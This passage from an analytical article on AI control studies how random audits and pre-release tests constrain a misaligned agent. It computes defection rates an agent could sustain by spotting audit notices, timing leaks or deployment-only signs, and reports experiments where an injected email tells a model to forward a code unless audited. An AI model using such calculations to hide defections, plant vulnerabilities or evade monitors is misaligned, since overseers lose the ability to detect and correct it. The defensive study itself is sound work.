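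In the first arrangement, an attacker who sees a guard at target 1 knows that targets 3 and 4 are open, and the defender loses 1. If target 1 has no guard, the attacker strikes it and the defender loses 2. The defender's average payoff is 2/3 × −1 + 1/3 × −2, or −4/3. Mixing the pairs leaves every target with the same protection but reduces the loss by a third, because the attacker learns less about the other targets from seeing target 1. The third arrangement, in which the attacker always sees the same thing at target 1, is the best possible if the leak is certain.

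Coverage alone therefore doesn't determine how much the defender loses from a leak, just as the audit rate alone doesn't determine how safe the agent is. Under the third arrangement, the defender loses 1/3 even if nothing leaks. Finding the best arrangement also appears to be hard in general. Xu and colleagues prove that a key step in their method is NP-hard, so no known way of doing that step stays fast as the number of targets grows. The comparison with AI agents is only partial, because the attacker in Xu and colleagues' model strikes once and chooses where, whereas an agent that needs 1,000 defections has to be right about the draw repeatedly.

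### Weighing the gain against the loss

So far the agent has had a fixed number of defections to complete and a fixed chance of survival that it will accept. It could instead judge each episode by what it stands to gain and lose. Let *g* be the gain from a successful defection and *L* the loss if overseers catch it, for example because they shut the agent down or retrain it. The expected result of defecting is (1 − *r*)*g* − *rL*, so the agent should defect if

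*r* < *g* / (*g* + *L*)

Substituting the formula for *r* turns this into a condition on the signal, *R* > [*a*/(1 − *a*)] × *L*/*g*. At a 2 per cent audit rate, a guessing agent defects if the loss is less than 49 times the gain, and an agent with an *R* of 10 defects if the loss is less than 490 times the gain.

For a single defection, this is equivalent to the threshold, because an agent that insists on 90 per cent survival behaves like one for which the loss is nine times the gain. The two stay close when a plan needs many defections. If the loss is nine times the gain from the whole plan, and each of the *N* defections contributes an equal share of that gain, the rule requires *R* to exceed 0.184*N*, while the threshold formula requires about 0.194*N*.

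However, the gain-and-loss rule applies to each episode separately, while *R* describes the average over all the episodes the agent accepts. The agent that defects 1,000 times in 2,000 episodes with a normally distributed signal faces an average risk of about one in 9,500, but the risk in the riskiest episode it accepts is about one in 2,400. An agent following the rule would skip that episode if the loss were more than about 2,400 times the gain, even if its signal were good enough on average.

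The rule also assumes that overseers can take back the gain when they catch the agent. They may be able to reverse a diverted payment, but they cannot make an accomplice forget a secret key. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which the agent keeps its gain even when caught. The model comes from the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that offenders weigh the gain from a crime against the probability and severity of punishment. The agent defects unless the audit probability *r* exceeds *g*/*L*, the gain divided by the penalty. For small risks this is almost the same rule. But if the gain is as large as the penalty, the agent defects even when it is certain of an audit, so neither its signal nor the audit rate matters.

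Heavier penalties may not be a good substitute for more audits. In a model by Agarwal and colleagues, the auditor is a second AI model that also responds to rewards, with a deduction for each audit. In the only equilibrium with these incentives, the auditor audits with a probability equal to the gain divided by the penalty, while the first agent's rate of good behaviour depends only on the auditor's rewards and deductions. Raising the penalty therefore leads to fewer audits and does not improve behaviour. Overseers avoid this if they fix the audit rate in advance and keep to it even after a long clean record.

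Delay weakens a penalty too. *Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) considers overseers who review an agent's tasks in blocks of *n* and restrict it only at the end of a block. It multiplies the agent's loss by δⁿ, where δ is how much the agent values something one period away relative to having it now. With δ at 0.99 a day, a penalty that arrives after 30 days has 74 per cent of its immediate weight. But impatience also makes waiting for opportunities less attractive. An agent that expects its company to replace it within a month cannot use a signal that takes two years to provide enough of them.

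Uncertainty about the draw can help the overseers in two ways. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, an economic analysis from the Global Priorities Institute, considers a principal who hides from an AI system whether a task is real or a test. A misaligned system may then reveal itself by misbehaving in a test, and it may also behave well in real tasks because they could be tests. By the rule above, good behavior dominates when *r* is higher than *g*/(*g* + *L*), and misbehavior in a test becomes possible when *r* is lower.

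All this assumes that the agent knows *r*, and it is not obvious how it could. To rely on the plan for 1,000 defections in 2,000 episodes, the agent must know that it misreads at most 0.26 per cent of audits. To establish this from experience with 95 per cent confidence, it would need to see 1,136 audited episodes without misreading one, and to learn afterwards that they were audits. At a 2 per cent audit rate, that would take about 57,000 episodes, while the plan includes only about 40 audits. If overseers never reveal which episodes they audited, the agent cannot learn *r* from experience, however many episodes it sees.

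This is a serious objection to the idea that an agent can calculate its risk precisely, but a weaker reason for overseers to relax. An agent could get its estimate from other sources, such as documents about the audit system or its training. Overseers may also supply feedback without meaning to. If they retrain the agent on the episodes they audit, as in Christiano's original proposal, the training can reward it for behaving well wherever the signs of an audit appear, without anyone telling it what the signs mean. Not knowing its own accuracy deters an agent only if it overestimates *r* or refuses to act on a risk it cannot estimate. An agent that underestimates *r* defects too often, and the overseers will probably catch it, though perhaps only after it has done some harm.

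### Why overseers should limit *R* first

In the threshold formula, the required *R* is proportional to *a*/(1 − *a*), the odds of an audit. Doubling the audit rate from 2 to 4 per cent therefore roughly doubles the *R* the agent needs for a given number of defections, or roughly halves the number of defections it can make at a given *R*. An agent with *R* of 10 can make 51 defections at a 2 per cent audit rate and 25 at 4 per cent. Reducing its *R* from 10 to 5 has the same effect as doubling the audit rate.

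Raising the audit rate takes many more auditors than removing the agent's clue. For the company with 1,000 episodes a day and two-hour audits, doubling the rate means hiring five more auditors. To hold an agent with *R* of 10 to the five defections that a guessing agent can make at a 2 per cent audit rate, the company would have to audit 17 per cent of episodes, which takes about 42 auditors. If *R* is 194, it would have to audit 80 per cent. If the agent never misreads an audit, no rate below 100 per cent helps. Removing the clue would hold the agent to five defections with the original five auditors, though somebody has to find the clue and redesign the audit.

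*Blindfold* reaches a similar conclusion about estimating an agent's average behaviour. If the agent can almost always recognise an audit, overseers must audit at least 95 per cent of episodes to get an estimate within five percentage points of the truth. At audit rates up to about a third, more audits make the published upper limit on the agent's defection rate wrong sooner, because the extra data narrow the margin of error faster than they reduce the distortion in the estimate. The paper also cites a result by Gans and Holden that random oversight deters an agent that maximises its own payoff only if the agent cannot learn before it acts whether it will be audited. Under the gain-and-loss rule, however, a partial leak may not end deterrence. If a leak raises *R* from 1 to 2, the agent is still deterred when the loss is more than 98 times the gain.

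A limit on *R* must cover rare clues as well as common ones. *Blindfold* offers a guarantee of roughly the right form: *u* is at most a fixed multiple of *m*, plus a remainder. Without the remainder, the multiple would be a cap on *R*. In the paper's illustration, the multiple is 1.65 and the remainder is one in a thousand. Such a guarantee is useful for bounding an average rate, but it still allows an agent to recognise one unaudited episode in a thousand with certainty, which gives it about 980 safe defections in a million episodes. Stopping an agent that needs only 20 would require a remainder of about two in 100,000.

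Testing cannot easily establish such a small number. Even in the simplest case, where overseers know exactly which clue to look for, they would need about 150,000 unaudited episodes without it to be 95 per cent confident that it appears in fewer than two in 100,000. *Blindfold* reports that 1,000 pairs of audited and unaudited runs were too few to certify a useful remainder for its own system. A cap on *R* therefore has to come mainly from the design. If the audit happens after the fact, for example, overseers know that *R* is 1 without measuring anything.

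Another approach changes the agent instead of the audit. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, trains language models so that their internal states contain less information about whether they are being evaluated. He shows that a model's behaviour can differ between evaluation and deployment only up to a limit set by how much of this information can be extracted from the internal states behind its decisions. In tests on several open-weight models, including some that researchers had made to misbehave after a certain date, the training reduced such misbehaviour without measurably harming the models' other work. The size and course of the effect varied between models.

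*Blindfold* describes the limit as a bound in terms of mutual information. Mutual information measures how much a signal reduces uncertainty on average, so a limit of this kind has the same weakness as AUROC when an agent waits for rare opportunities. In the example above, the two-valued signal contains about 180 times as much information about the draw as the rare but certain sign, yet it allows far fewer defections over a million episodes. Training could therefore remove 99 per cent of the information and leave the more dangerous sign intact.

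Limiting *R* also does not help against an agent that needs very few defections, since a guessing agent can make five at a 2 per cent audit rate. Against such an agent, the overseers have to audit more, recognise more of the defections they examine, or make serious harm require more steps. A signal increases the auditing they need. To hold an agent that needs three defections to a 90 per cent chance of survival, they need nine auditors to cover 3.5 per cent of episodes if it has no signal, and 66 auditors to cover 26 per cent if its *R* is 10.

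## A coding assistant tested 1,000 times before release

Companies do much of their checking before release. If an agent defects in even one audited episode during this testing, it can lose every opportunity to defect after release, but if it passes, it may never be audited again.

Kovařík and colleagues analyse this situation with an invented example. A company runs its new coding assistant on 1,000 tests. If the company releases it, customers will use it 10,000 times. In each of these episodes, the agent either complies, by writing secure code, or defects, by planting a vulnerability. The company releases the agent only if it sees no defection in the tests. It thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the agent is misaligned, which here means that the agent prefers to defect once released. An aligned agent always complies.

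### If the defection rate is fixed

The simplest argument for safety is that a bad agent would have slipped up in 1,000 tests. Suppose a misaligned agent defects in a random 1 per cent of episodes, whatever the company does. It passes all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. An aligned agent always passes, so a clean result lowers the odds that the agent is misaligned from even to less than 1 in 20,000. If the agent is misaligned after all, customers will receive vulnerable code about 100 times.

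The argument depends on the assumed defection rate. A misaligned agent that defects in 0.1 per cent of episodes passes all 1,000 tests 37 per cent of the time, so a clean result lowers the probability of misalignment only from 50 to 27 per cent. If the agent defects in 0.01 per cent of episodes, the probability falls only to 47.5 per cent. An agent that adapts to the tests has a strong incentive to defect so rarely that they are unlikely to catch it.

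### If the agent recognises every test

An agent that recognises every test can pass them all and then defect in all 10,000 uses, so even after a million tests the company would not know which kind of agent it has. Kovařík and colleagues point out that this holds only if the agent cares solely about what happens after release. Testing would still expose an agent that cut corners wherever it could, including in tests.

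Even here, the tests can show the minimum the agent is able to do, because it can fail on purpose but cannot solve a problem beyond its ability. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) includes this asymmetry in a model of a company that tests an agent before deciding what to permit it to do. In its model, the tests can screen out misalignment if more capable agents are less biased, but if more capable agents are more biased, the company can do no better than offer every agent the same permissions.

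### If the agent cannot tell at all

Now suppose the tests look exactly like real use and the agent remembers nothing from one episode to the next. It can't behave differently in the two, so all it can choose is a single probability *p* of defecting in any episode. With *n* tests, it passes with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If each defection after release is worth 1 to the agent and everything else is worth nothing, its expected payoff is

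10,000 × (1 − *p*)ⁿ × *p*

Differentiating with respect to *p* and setting the result to zero gives 1 − *p* = *np*, so the best rate is *p* = 1/(*n* + 1). With 1,000 tests, this is 1 in 1,001. The agent then passes with probability (1,000/1,001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. If it passes, it defects about 10 times in the 10,000 uses that follow.

The 37 per cent is close to 1/*e* and hardly changes with the number of tests. If the company ran 10,000 tests, the agent would lower its defection rate to about 1 in 10,000 and would defect only once on average after release. It would still pass 37 per cent of the time, so the company would be no more likely to catch it beforehand.

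*Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) reports that frontier models can keep to rates even lower than 1 in 1,000 when asked to.

The figure of 37 per cent depends on a very particular agent, however. It must be exactly indifferent between complying after release and never being released. Let *c* be the value to the agent of complying in one real use, on a scale where no release is worth 0 and a defection is worth 1. The best rate is then

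*p* = 1 − *n* / ((*n* + 1)(1 − *c*))

or zero if this is negative. Small changes in *c* have large effects.

| Value of complying after release (*c*) | Best defection rate | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Average defections in 10,000 uses if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0 | 0.10% | 37% | 10 |
| −0.001 | 0.20% | 14% | 20 |
| −0.01 | 1.09% | 1 in 57,000 | 109 |

The agent complies in nearly all of its 10,000 uses, so even a tiny value for each adds up. At *c* = 0.001, complying throughout is worth 10 to the agent, more than it would get from a 37 per cent chance of defecting 10 times and complying in the remaining uses. At *c* = −0.01, complying throughout is worth −100, so the agent gains from release only if it defects more than 100 times. The tests nearly always catch an agent that defects this often.

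*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, shows that, given enough tests, an agent that would rather not be released than comply will almost certainly fail, while one that would rather comply than not be released will behave perfectly both before and after release. The company gets what it wants in either case. The 37 per cent figure applies to an agent on the boundary between the two. Nobody knows where a real misaligned agent would fall relative to that boundary, so the company should not treat 37 per cent as an estimate.

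### If some episodes give themselves away

A more plausible agent resembles the earlier one that rarely sees a sign of whether it is being tested, but can be certain when it does. For example, a task might refer to a security flaw that researchers discovered after the tests ended, which would prove that the agent is in use. A task copied from a famous benchmark might prove that it is in a test.

Kovařík and colleagues take this version from *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, whose three authors also worked on the coding-assistant paper. When the agent sees a sign, it complies if the sign indicates a test and defects if it indicates real use. The choice is harder in an unmarked episode, where the agent's best option may be to always comply, always defect, or randomise.

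The recognition rate *u* is now the share of uses that show a decisive sign. Let *v* be the share of tests that show a sign of being tests, and *c* be zero again. Suppose the agent has complied in every unmarked episode and now considers defecting in a very small share *y* of them.

1. There are *n*(1 − *v*) unmarked tests, so its chance of passing falls by about *n*(1 − *v*)*y*.
2. If it fails, it loses the safe defections it was going to make, which are worth *u* per use. The expected loss is *n*(1 − *v*)*yu*.
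3. If it passes, it gains extra defections in the unmarked uses, worth (1 − *u*)*y* per use.

The agent should therefore comply in every unmarked episode if

*n*(1 − *v*) × *u* / (1 − *u*) ≥ 1

If the agent can't recognise any of the 1,000 tests as a test, *u* needs to be only 1 in 1,001. So if about ten of the 10,000 uses show a decisive sign that they are unaudited, the agent's best strategy is to pass every test and defect only in those ten uses. It is then certain to make ten defections, whereas an agent without such signs has a 37 per cent chance of doing so.

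The table shows how the outcome depends on which episodes the agent can recognize as tests or real uses, and what happens if the company runs ten times as many tests. The defection counts are averages over 10,000 uses, assuming the company releases the agent.

| Tests that show a sign | Uses that show a sign | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Defections after 1,000 tests | Chance of passing 10,000 tests | Defections after 10,000 tests |
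|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 37% | 10 | 37% | 1 |
| None | 1 in 2,000 | 61% | 10 | 100% | 5 |
| None | 1 in 100 | 100% | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| 90% | None | 37% | 100 | 37% | 10 |

If 1 in 100 uses shows a sign, more tests change nothing, because the agent already complies in all of them and its 100 defections come in episodes that no test resembles. If 1 in 2,000 uses shows a sign, more tests make the agent more likely to pass. With 1,000 tests, it risks defecting in some unmarked episodes, and the company has a 39 per cent chance of catching it. With 10,000 tests, those risks are no longer worth taking, so the agent defects only at its five safe opportunities. The company then gets fewer defections in use but has no chance of finding out that the agent is misaligned. Santos-Grueiro argues more generally that wider test coverage can shift misbehaviour into conditions that mark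 deployment instead of removing it.

Kovařík and colleagues explain the waiting partly by what the agent infers when it sees no sign. If it expects a sign once it is in use, seeing none suggests that it is still in a test. This explanation works well when most uses show a sign. When only 1 in 100 does, the agent learns almost nothing from seeing none, and it waits because failing a test would prevent it from defecting safely later.

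The reverse holds when tests show a sign that they are tests and uses do not. An unmarked episode is then probably real, and the agent can defect in it more often. Its best rate in unmarked episodes is 1/((*n* + 1)(1 − *v*)), which is about 1 per cent if 90 per cent of 1,000 tests show a sign. A thousand tests of which 900 are recognisable restrain the agent about as much as 100 unrecognisable ones, so here the company gains from running more tests or from removing the signs from the ones it has. If *c* is zero and no use shows a sign, defecting in every unmarked episode is the agent's best choice only when fewer than one of the 1,000 tests is unmarked on average.

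How long an agent will wait for a sign also depends on how much it dislikes complying. Suppose it loses as much by complying once as it gains by defecting once. If fewer than half of uses show a sign, an agent that defected only when it saw one would comply more often than it defected, and would be worse off than if it were never released. It therefore has to risk defecting in episodes without a sign, and enough tests will almost certainly catch it.

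### Signs that are strong but not certain

A sign is no longer decisive if it sometimes appears in a test. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* proves that if every sign the agent might see has at least some fixed chance of appearing in each test, enough tests will almost certainly catch an agent that would rather not be released than comply. This holds however accurate the signs are, as long as none is certain.

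"Enough" can be a large number, though. Suppose an agent with *c* = 0 defects only when it sees a particular sign, whose separation ratio is *R*. If the sign appears in at least one test on average, the agent's best plan gives it the usual 37 per cent chance of passing and about 10,000*R*/(*n* + 1) defections after release. With *n* = 1,000 tests, this is about 10*R* defections, which is proportional to *R*, as in the threshold formula for audits during use.

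Suppose the sign appears in 1 of every 100 uses and 1 of every 10,000 tests, so that *R* is 100. With 1,000 tests, the agent can defect at every sign, pass 90 per cent of the time and make 100 defections after release. With 10,000 tests, it still makes 100 defections after release but passes only 37 per cent of the time. The company would need about 100,000 tests to limit it to 10 defections.

The company needs far fewer tests if it puts the sign into more of them. If the sign appears in 1 of every 100 tests, as it does in use, *R* is 1, and 1,000 tests are enough to limit the agent to 10 defections. The company must know which sign the agent relies on and be able to stage it, which may be impossible for some real situations.

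### Testing first or auditing during use

Suppose the company can carry out only 1,000 careful evaluations. It can run them all as tests before release, or it can release the agent at once, audit a random 10 per cent of the 10,000 uses after they happen, and withdraw the agent as soon as an audit finds a defection. The table gives the agent's chance of completing the defections it needs if it uses its best strategy and audit results are immediate.

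| Defections needed (*N*) | Tests first, agent cannot tell | Tests first, agent sees a decisive sign in 1% of uses | Audits during use, either agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 100% | 90% |
| 5 | 41% | 100% | 59% |
| 20 | 8% | 100% | 12% |

Testing first is better for the company in every row if the agent cannot tell tests from use. The agent would do better to defect only in use, but it has to defect at the same rate throughout, and a rate high enough to produce 20 defections in use will usually produce at least one in the tests. Audits during use can catch it only in the episodes where it defects. In a similar game where the agent needs only one defection to win and the overseers can audit 1 per cent of episodes, the overseers win about 5.5 per cent of the time by auditing first if the agent cannot tell episodes apart, but only 1 per cent of the time if it can.

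Another advantage of testing first is that a defection in a test harms nobody. When an audit during use finds a vulnerability, a customer already has it. An agent that defected in every episode would plant an average of nine other vulnerabilities before an audit caught it.

Testing first loses this advantage if the agent can recognise even a small share of real uses. If 1 per cent of them contain a decisive sign, the agent passes every test and then has about 100 opportunities to misbehave that nobody will examine. The sign doesn't help it evade after-the-fact audits, because those depend on a random draw that the company controls. Testing first depends on how realistic the tests are, which the company may be unable to verify.

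A company that is unsure could divide its effort. With 500 tests and after-the-fact audits of 5 per cent of uses, an agent that recognised every test could complete no more than 19 defections on average before an audit caught it. This is about twice as many as with 1,000 audits during use, but the company would keep some protection against an agent that would defect in a test, where it does no harm.

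### Memory

Most of these results assume that the agent remembers nothing between episodes. An agent that could count would know after 1,000 episodes that the tests were over. The company can prevent this by running identical copies of the agent in parallel, or by resetting it to the same initial state each time. Developers may have other reasons to make a system forget. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives the example of a medical system that looks for suitable blood donors and deletes what it knows about unsuitable patients. But a coding assistant that forgets every previous task is less useful than one that remembers the project, and customers may not accept it.

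Memory also makes weak clues more dangerous. A clue that only slightly favours real use is of little value to an agent that sees it once, but Santos-Grueiro notes that even noisy clues may be enough in the worst case if the agent can add them up over time.

If the agent does remember, the company can make the number of tests unpredictable. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* studies a simpler case with one real task after the tests. The company picks a whole number from 0 to 1,000 uniformly at random, runs that many tests, and releases the agent if it complies in all of them. An agent that would rather not be released than comply does best to defect in its first episode, which has only a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the real task.

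The weakness is that the company must commit to the number of tests it draws. If it draws zero, it has to give the real task to an agent it has never tested. A company that seriously suspects misalignment would rather run a few more tests, and an agent that expects this can behave well for longer. The paper shows that if the company cannot commit in advance and the agent has perfect memory, the company can do no better in equilibrium than rely on what it believed before testing. If the agent forgets, the company can still use tests to screen out misalignment without committing in advance.

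### Harm that nobody notices, and honest mistakes

The company has so far recognised every defection. In the last version of their model, Kovařík and colleagues give the agent a further option called "pretend". An agent that pretends does whatever best serves its own aims without any risk of detection, such as leaving a weakness so subtle that reviewers take it for an ordinary design choice. Pretending is worth less to the agent than defecting openly but more than complying, so a misaligned agent never simply complies.

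To see how much this matters, we can replace *c* in the earlier formula with the value of pretending. Once an unnoticed act is worth more than about a thousandth of an open defection, the agent pretends in every episode and always passes 1,000 tests. If it is worth a twentieth, the agent gains as much over 10,000 uses as it would from 500 open defections. Without this option, and with *c* at zero, the agent could expect to gain only as much as from 3.7 open defections, counting the times it fails the tests. Kovařík and colleagues warn against concluding from the version with perfect tests that a large enough test set can make harm as small as we like. It cannot if the agent can do harm that the tests do not detect, or can sometimes be sure that it is in use.

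The release rule is also too strict for most companies to use. An aligned agent will sometimes write insecure code by accident. If it does so in 1 of every 1,000 tasks and the company cannot distinguish accidents from defections, the agent will pass all 1,000 tests only 37 per cent of the time, the same rate as the misaligned agent with *c* at zero. If the company allows one failure, the aligned agent passes 74 per cent of the time, but the misaligned one can raise its defection rate to about 1.6 in 1,000. Assuming it writes no insecure code by accident, the misaligned agent then passes 52 per cent of the time and defects 16 times after release, compared with 37 per cent and 10 times under the strict rule.

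If the agent fails a test, the company will probably retrain it or build another, then test again. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* notes that a misaligned agent may be less restrained if it expects a successor with similar aims to get another chance at release.

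## An audit system that reveals which episodes it has chosen

An audit system that makes its random draw before the agent acts may treat the selected episodes differently, for example by showing a notice or running an extra check. *Blindfold*, an October 2026 preprint by Zhu, Zuo and Sun, asks whether random audits still give a valid estimate of an agent's defection rate if the agent can observe such differences before it acts. Most of the systems it considers are still proposals, so designers can use the answer before anyone deploys them at scale.

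### How far the estimate can be wrong

The natural estimate of the defection rate is the share of audited episodes in which the overseers find a defection. If the agent defects whenever it is confident that an episode is unaudited, it defects in a share *m* of audited episodes and a share *u* of unaudited ones. The estimate is then *m* on average, while the true rate over all episodes is *am* + (1 − *a*)*u*. So the estimate is too low by

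*am* + (1 − *a*)*u* − *m* = (1 − *a*)(*u* − *m*)

In the earlier example with 1,000 episodes, *a* was 2 per cent, *u* was 50 per cent and *m* was 10 per cent. If the agent defected wherever it was confident, it would defect in 49.2 per cent of episodes. The overseers would find two defections in 20 audits and estimate a defection rate of 10 per cent.

The agent can use a stricter or looser rule for what counts as confident, and each rule has its own *u* and *m*. The total variation distance, *D*, is the largest value of *u* − *m* over all the rules the agent could use. It is 0 if an audit makes no difference to what the agent observes, and 1 if the agent can always tell whether an episode is audited. The estimate can therefore be too low by at most (1 − *a*)*D*, which happens when the agent uses the rule that maximizes *u* − *m*.

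This result assumes that an audit affects the agent's behaviour only through what the agent observes. It assumes nothing about the agent's motives, so it also covers an agent that has no aims of its own but follows instructions an outsider has hidden in the text it reads (a prompt injection).

In the paper's constructed example, a user asks an agent to summarise an inbox, and one email tells the agent to forward a security code to an outside address unless it sees an audit notice. The overseers audit 20 per cent of episodes, and the system shows a notice in exactly those. In a simulation of 500 episodes, a scripted agent attempts the violation in 396 (79.2 per cent). The overseers estimate this rate at 0.0 per cent, with a 95 per cent upper limit of 6.1 per cent. When *D* is 1, the formula allows an error of up to 80 percentage points, so the error of 79.2 points here is almost the worst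 case.

Suppose overseers find defections in 10 per cent of audits. The agent may see no sign of the draw and defect in 10 per cent of all episodes. Or it may see the draw in a fifth of episodes, where it always defects if the episode is unaudited and never if it is audited, and defect in one in eight of the rest. It would then defect in 10 per cent of audited episodes but 30 per cent of unaudited ones. *Blindfold* proves that no method that uses only audit results can tell such cases apart. Overseers who know only that *D* is at most 0.2 therefore have to allow for a defection rate in unaudited episodes up to 20 percentage points above the rate they found in audits.

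### Why auditing more helps little

To keep the error within 5 points, overseers must audit at least 1 − 0.05/*D* of all episodes. The table applies this minimum to the company with 1,000 episodes a day and two-hour audits.

| *D* | Audit rate needed | Full-time auditors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 238 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 225 |
| 0.2 | 75% | 188 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 125 |
| 0.05 | any | any |

Reducing *D* from 1 to 0.5 saves only 13 auditors. Partly fixing a bad leak therefore achieves little, and the company has to bring *D* close to zero.

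Even these figures overstate how much extra audits help. More audits reduce the error in the overall average only because audited episodes, where the agent behaves better, make up more of the total. The agent still defects in a share *u* of the unaudited episodes, and the overseers still find a share *m* in the audited ones. If they use *m* to estimate the defection rate in unaudited episodes, their error is *u* − *m* at every audit rate.

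### Why the published limit fails only later

Overseers usually publish an upper limit, which is the estimate plus a margin for chance. At first the margin is wide enough to hide the error. Take the agent that sees a conclusive sign in 1 per cent of unaudited episodes and defects only then. At a 2 per cent audit rate and 1,000 episodes a day, it defects about ten times a day and the audits never catch it. As calculated earlier, overseers with a clean record at this rate can say that the agent has defected at most 148 times. This limit is correct for the first 15 days and too low after that, although the record stays clean.

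Overseers who check the results every day also need a margin that allows for repeated checks, because each check is another chance to get a false limit through bad luck. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated 200 streams of audited episodes and recomputed ordinary 95 per cent intervals after every episode, up to 3,000. These intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5 per cent of streams, compared with 99.5 per cent for intervals designed for continuous monitoring.

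*Blindfold* uses limits of the second kind and builds on *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024), which showed how to keep such a limit valid while labelling only some of the examples. That method is sound when choosing an example for labelling cannot change it, but an agent that detects, before it acts, that an episode has been chosen for audit can change what the auditors find.

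Let *κ* be the exploited gap, which is the value of *u* − *m* that a particular agent actually achieves. It cannot exceed *D*. Let *p* be the agent's true average defection rate, and *α* the accepted probability that the limit fails by chance. After *n* episodes, the margin is roughly the square root of 2*p*(1/*a* − *p*) ln(1/*α*)/*n*. The limit becomes unreliable when the margin has shrunk to the size of the error, (1 − *a*)*κ*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives

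*n*\* ≈ 2*p*(1/*a* − *p*) ln(1/*α*) / ((1 − *a*)²*κ*²)

The approximation needs a sample with at least about 20 defections. With *κ* at 0.075 (the paper's measurement from a real model), *p* at about 21 per cent and *α* at 5 per cent, the limit fails after about 1,600 episodes if overseers audit 20 per cent of them, and after about 4,900 if they audit 5 per cent. For an audit rate of 2 per cent, the formula gives about 12,000 episodes, or 12 days at 1,000 a day. Because *κ* is squared, an agent that exploits a gap half as large takes about four times as long to falsify the limit. A short trial in which the limit holds is therefore weak evidence that the audit system doesn't leak.

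### Frequent and rare defection

An agent may get what it wants long before its defections would exceed the overseers' limit. If the agent with the rare but certain sign needs only 20 defections, it has them after about two days and can behave well from then on, so the overseers' claim of at most 148 defections will never be false.

*D* measures how far an agent can distort an average, as the earlier comparison of two signals showed. For an agent that defects rarely and must not be caught, the separation ratio *R* matters instead.

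The paper's guarantee for rare violations, the one with a multiple and a remainder, comes closer to *R*. For any multiple *b* of at least 1, let the remainder *E* be the largest value of *u* − *bm* over all rules the agent could use. Then

*u* ≤ *bm* + *E*

When *b* = 1, *E* equals *D*. Suppose the overseers find defections in 0.1 per cent of audits. With the earlier values of 1.65 for *b* and 0.001 for *E*, the agent defects in at most 0.265 per cent of unaudited episodes. If the overseers knew only that *D* was at most 0.05, they would have to allow for 5.1 per cent. To get an upper limit on the average defection rate over all episodes, they multiply their published limit by *a* + (1 − *a*)*b* and add (1 − *a*)*E*.

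*E* is above zero only if some rule gives the agent an *R* above *b*. Larger multiples are therefore useful for comparing the earlier two-valued signal, whose *R* is 10, with the rare but certain sign.

| Multiple (*b*) | *E* for the two-valued signal | *E* for the rare but certain sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.01 |

The two-valued signal is 82 times worse than the rare sign by the usual measure, shown in the first row. At a multiple of 10, the two-valued signal no longer counts, while the rare sign counts as much as before. Overseers who worry about an agent that needs many safe defections should therefore ask for *E* at a large multiple as well as *D*.

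### What leaked, and what a real model did with it

To test whether an audit system would reveal in practice which episodes it had chosen, Zhu and colleagues built a monitor that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. They tested the monitor in AgentDojo, a public test environment that simulates office work with email, calendars and files. In audited episodes, the monitor ran an unannounced extra check. The researchers ran 1,000 pairs of episodes with scripted actions. Both episodes in a pair began from the same state, but only one was audited. They then compared what an agent would have observed in each.

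The content of the responses did not detectably reveal which episodes were audited. No pair differed in the monitor's decision or in the recorded part of its reply, which puts *D* for content at 0.028 or less across the six kinds of action tested. Timing revealed the audited episodes almost completely, with a *D* of at least 0.99 from a single observation. The extra check took a few milliseconds, and an agent could have inferred the delay from information its tools returned anyway. When several episodes shared a computer, their combined load also revealed information about auditing, with a *D* of at least 0.43 for two episodes and 0.18 for twenty.

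The timing leak arose because the researchers chose to repeat some of the monitor's work before the act, so it may not be typical. A small test on a second system also suggested a leak but could not rule out that there was none. The result for content is reassuring only to a degree, because a *D* of 0.028 would still allow a conclusive sign in 2.8 per cent of unaudited episodes. At a 2 per cent audit rate, that is about 27,000 safe defections in a million episodes.

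The researchers also tested whether a real model would use a leak. They gave gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, 560 combinations of an ordinary task and a malicious instruction hidden in the material, which included an order to skip the harmful step if the model saw an audit notice. The model attempted the harmful step in 22.1 per cent of episodes without a notice and 14.6 per cent of episodes with one. The notice was a perfect signal (*D* = 1), but the exploited gap, the difference between these two rates, was only 0.075.

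The model's behaviour corresponds to a separation ratio, *R*, of about 1.5. At a 2 per cent audit rate and 90 per cent survival, an agent with that ratio could defect seven times, compared with five for an agent that guesses. An agent that made full use of the notice could defect any number of times.

This gap does not reliably predict what a more capable or more determined agent would do. The model was following an outsider's instruction, and did so unreliably, whereas an agent with its own reasons to avoid audits might check for the notice every time. The gap also varies between models for reasons unrelated to audits. The researchers tried three other models. One showed a similar effect, and the other two followed the hidden instructions so rarely that there was almost no effect to measure.

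Even the small gap made a published limit false. In a live run of 4,000 episodes with a 20 per cent audit rate and a visible notice, the model attempted the harmful step in 20.5 per cent of episodes, while the upper limit at the end was 19.0 per cent. The limit had been false since episode 2,687, and the researchers had predicted that it would fail between episodes 900 and 3,500. In a matching run without the notice, the limit held throughout. The researchers chose this analysis after the run, and the test they had registered in advance gave only partial support after 3,000 episodes. An error of 1.5 percentage points would also matter little to most overseers, so the run is better evidence for the mechanism than for a large practical danger.

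The paper does not establish that a real model exploits audit notices spontaneously. When the hidden instruction did not mention the notice, attempts on the most vulnerable combinations fell from 83.1 to 75.7 per cent, but after correction for multiple tests this could be chance. It also does not establish that a real model exploits timing. When the researchers gave the model the processing time in plain text and the hidden instruction said to skip the step if processing was slow, attempts fell from 71.3 to 64.7 per cent, which could also be chance. Only a script broke the limit through timing. Because the model started each episode afresh, the experiments could not show whether an agent would learn to recognise audits over time.

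### Drawing after the act

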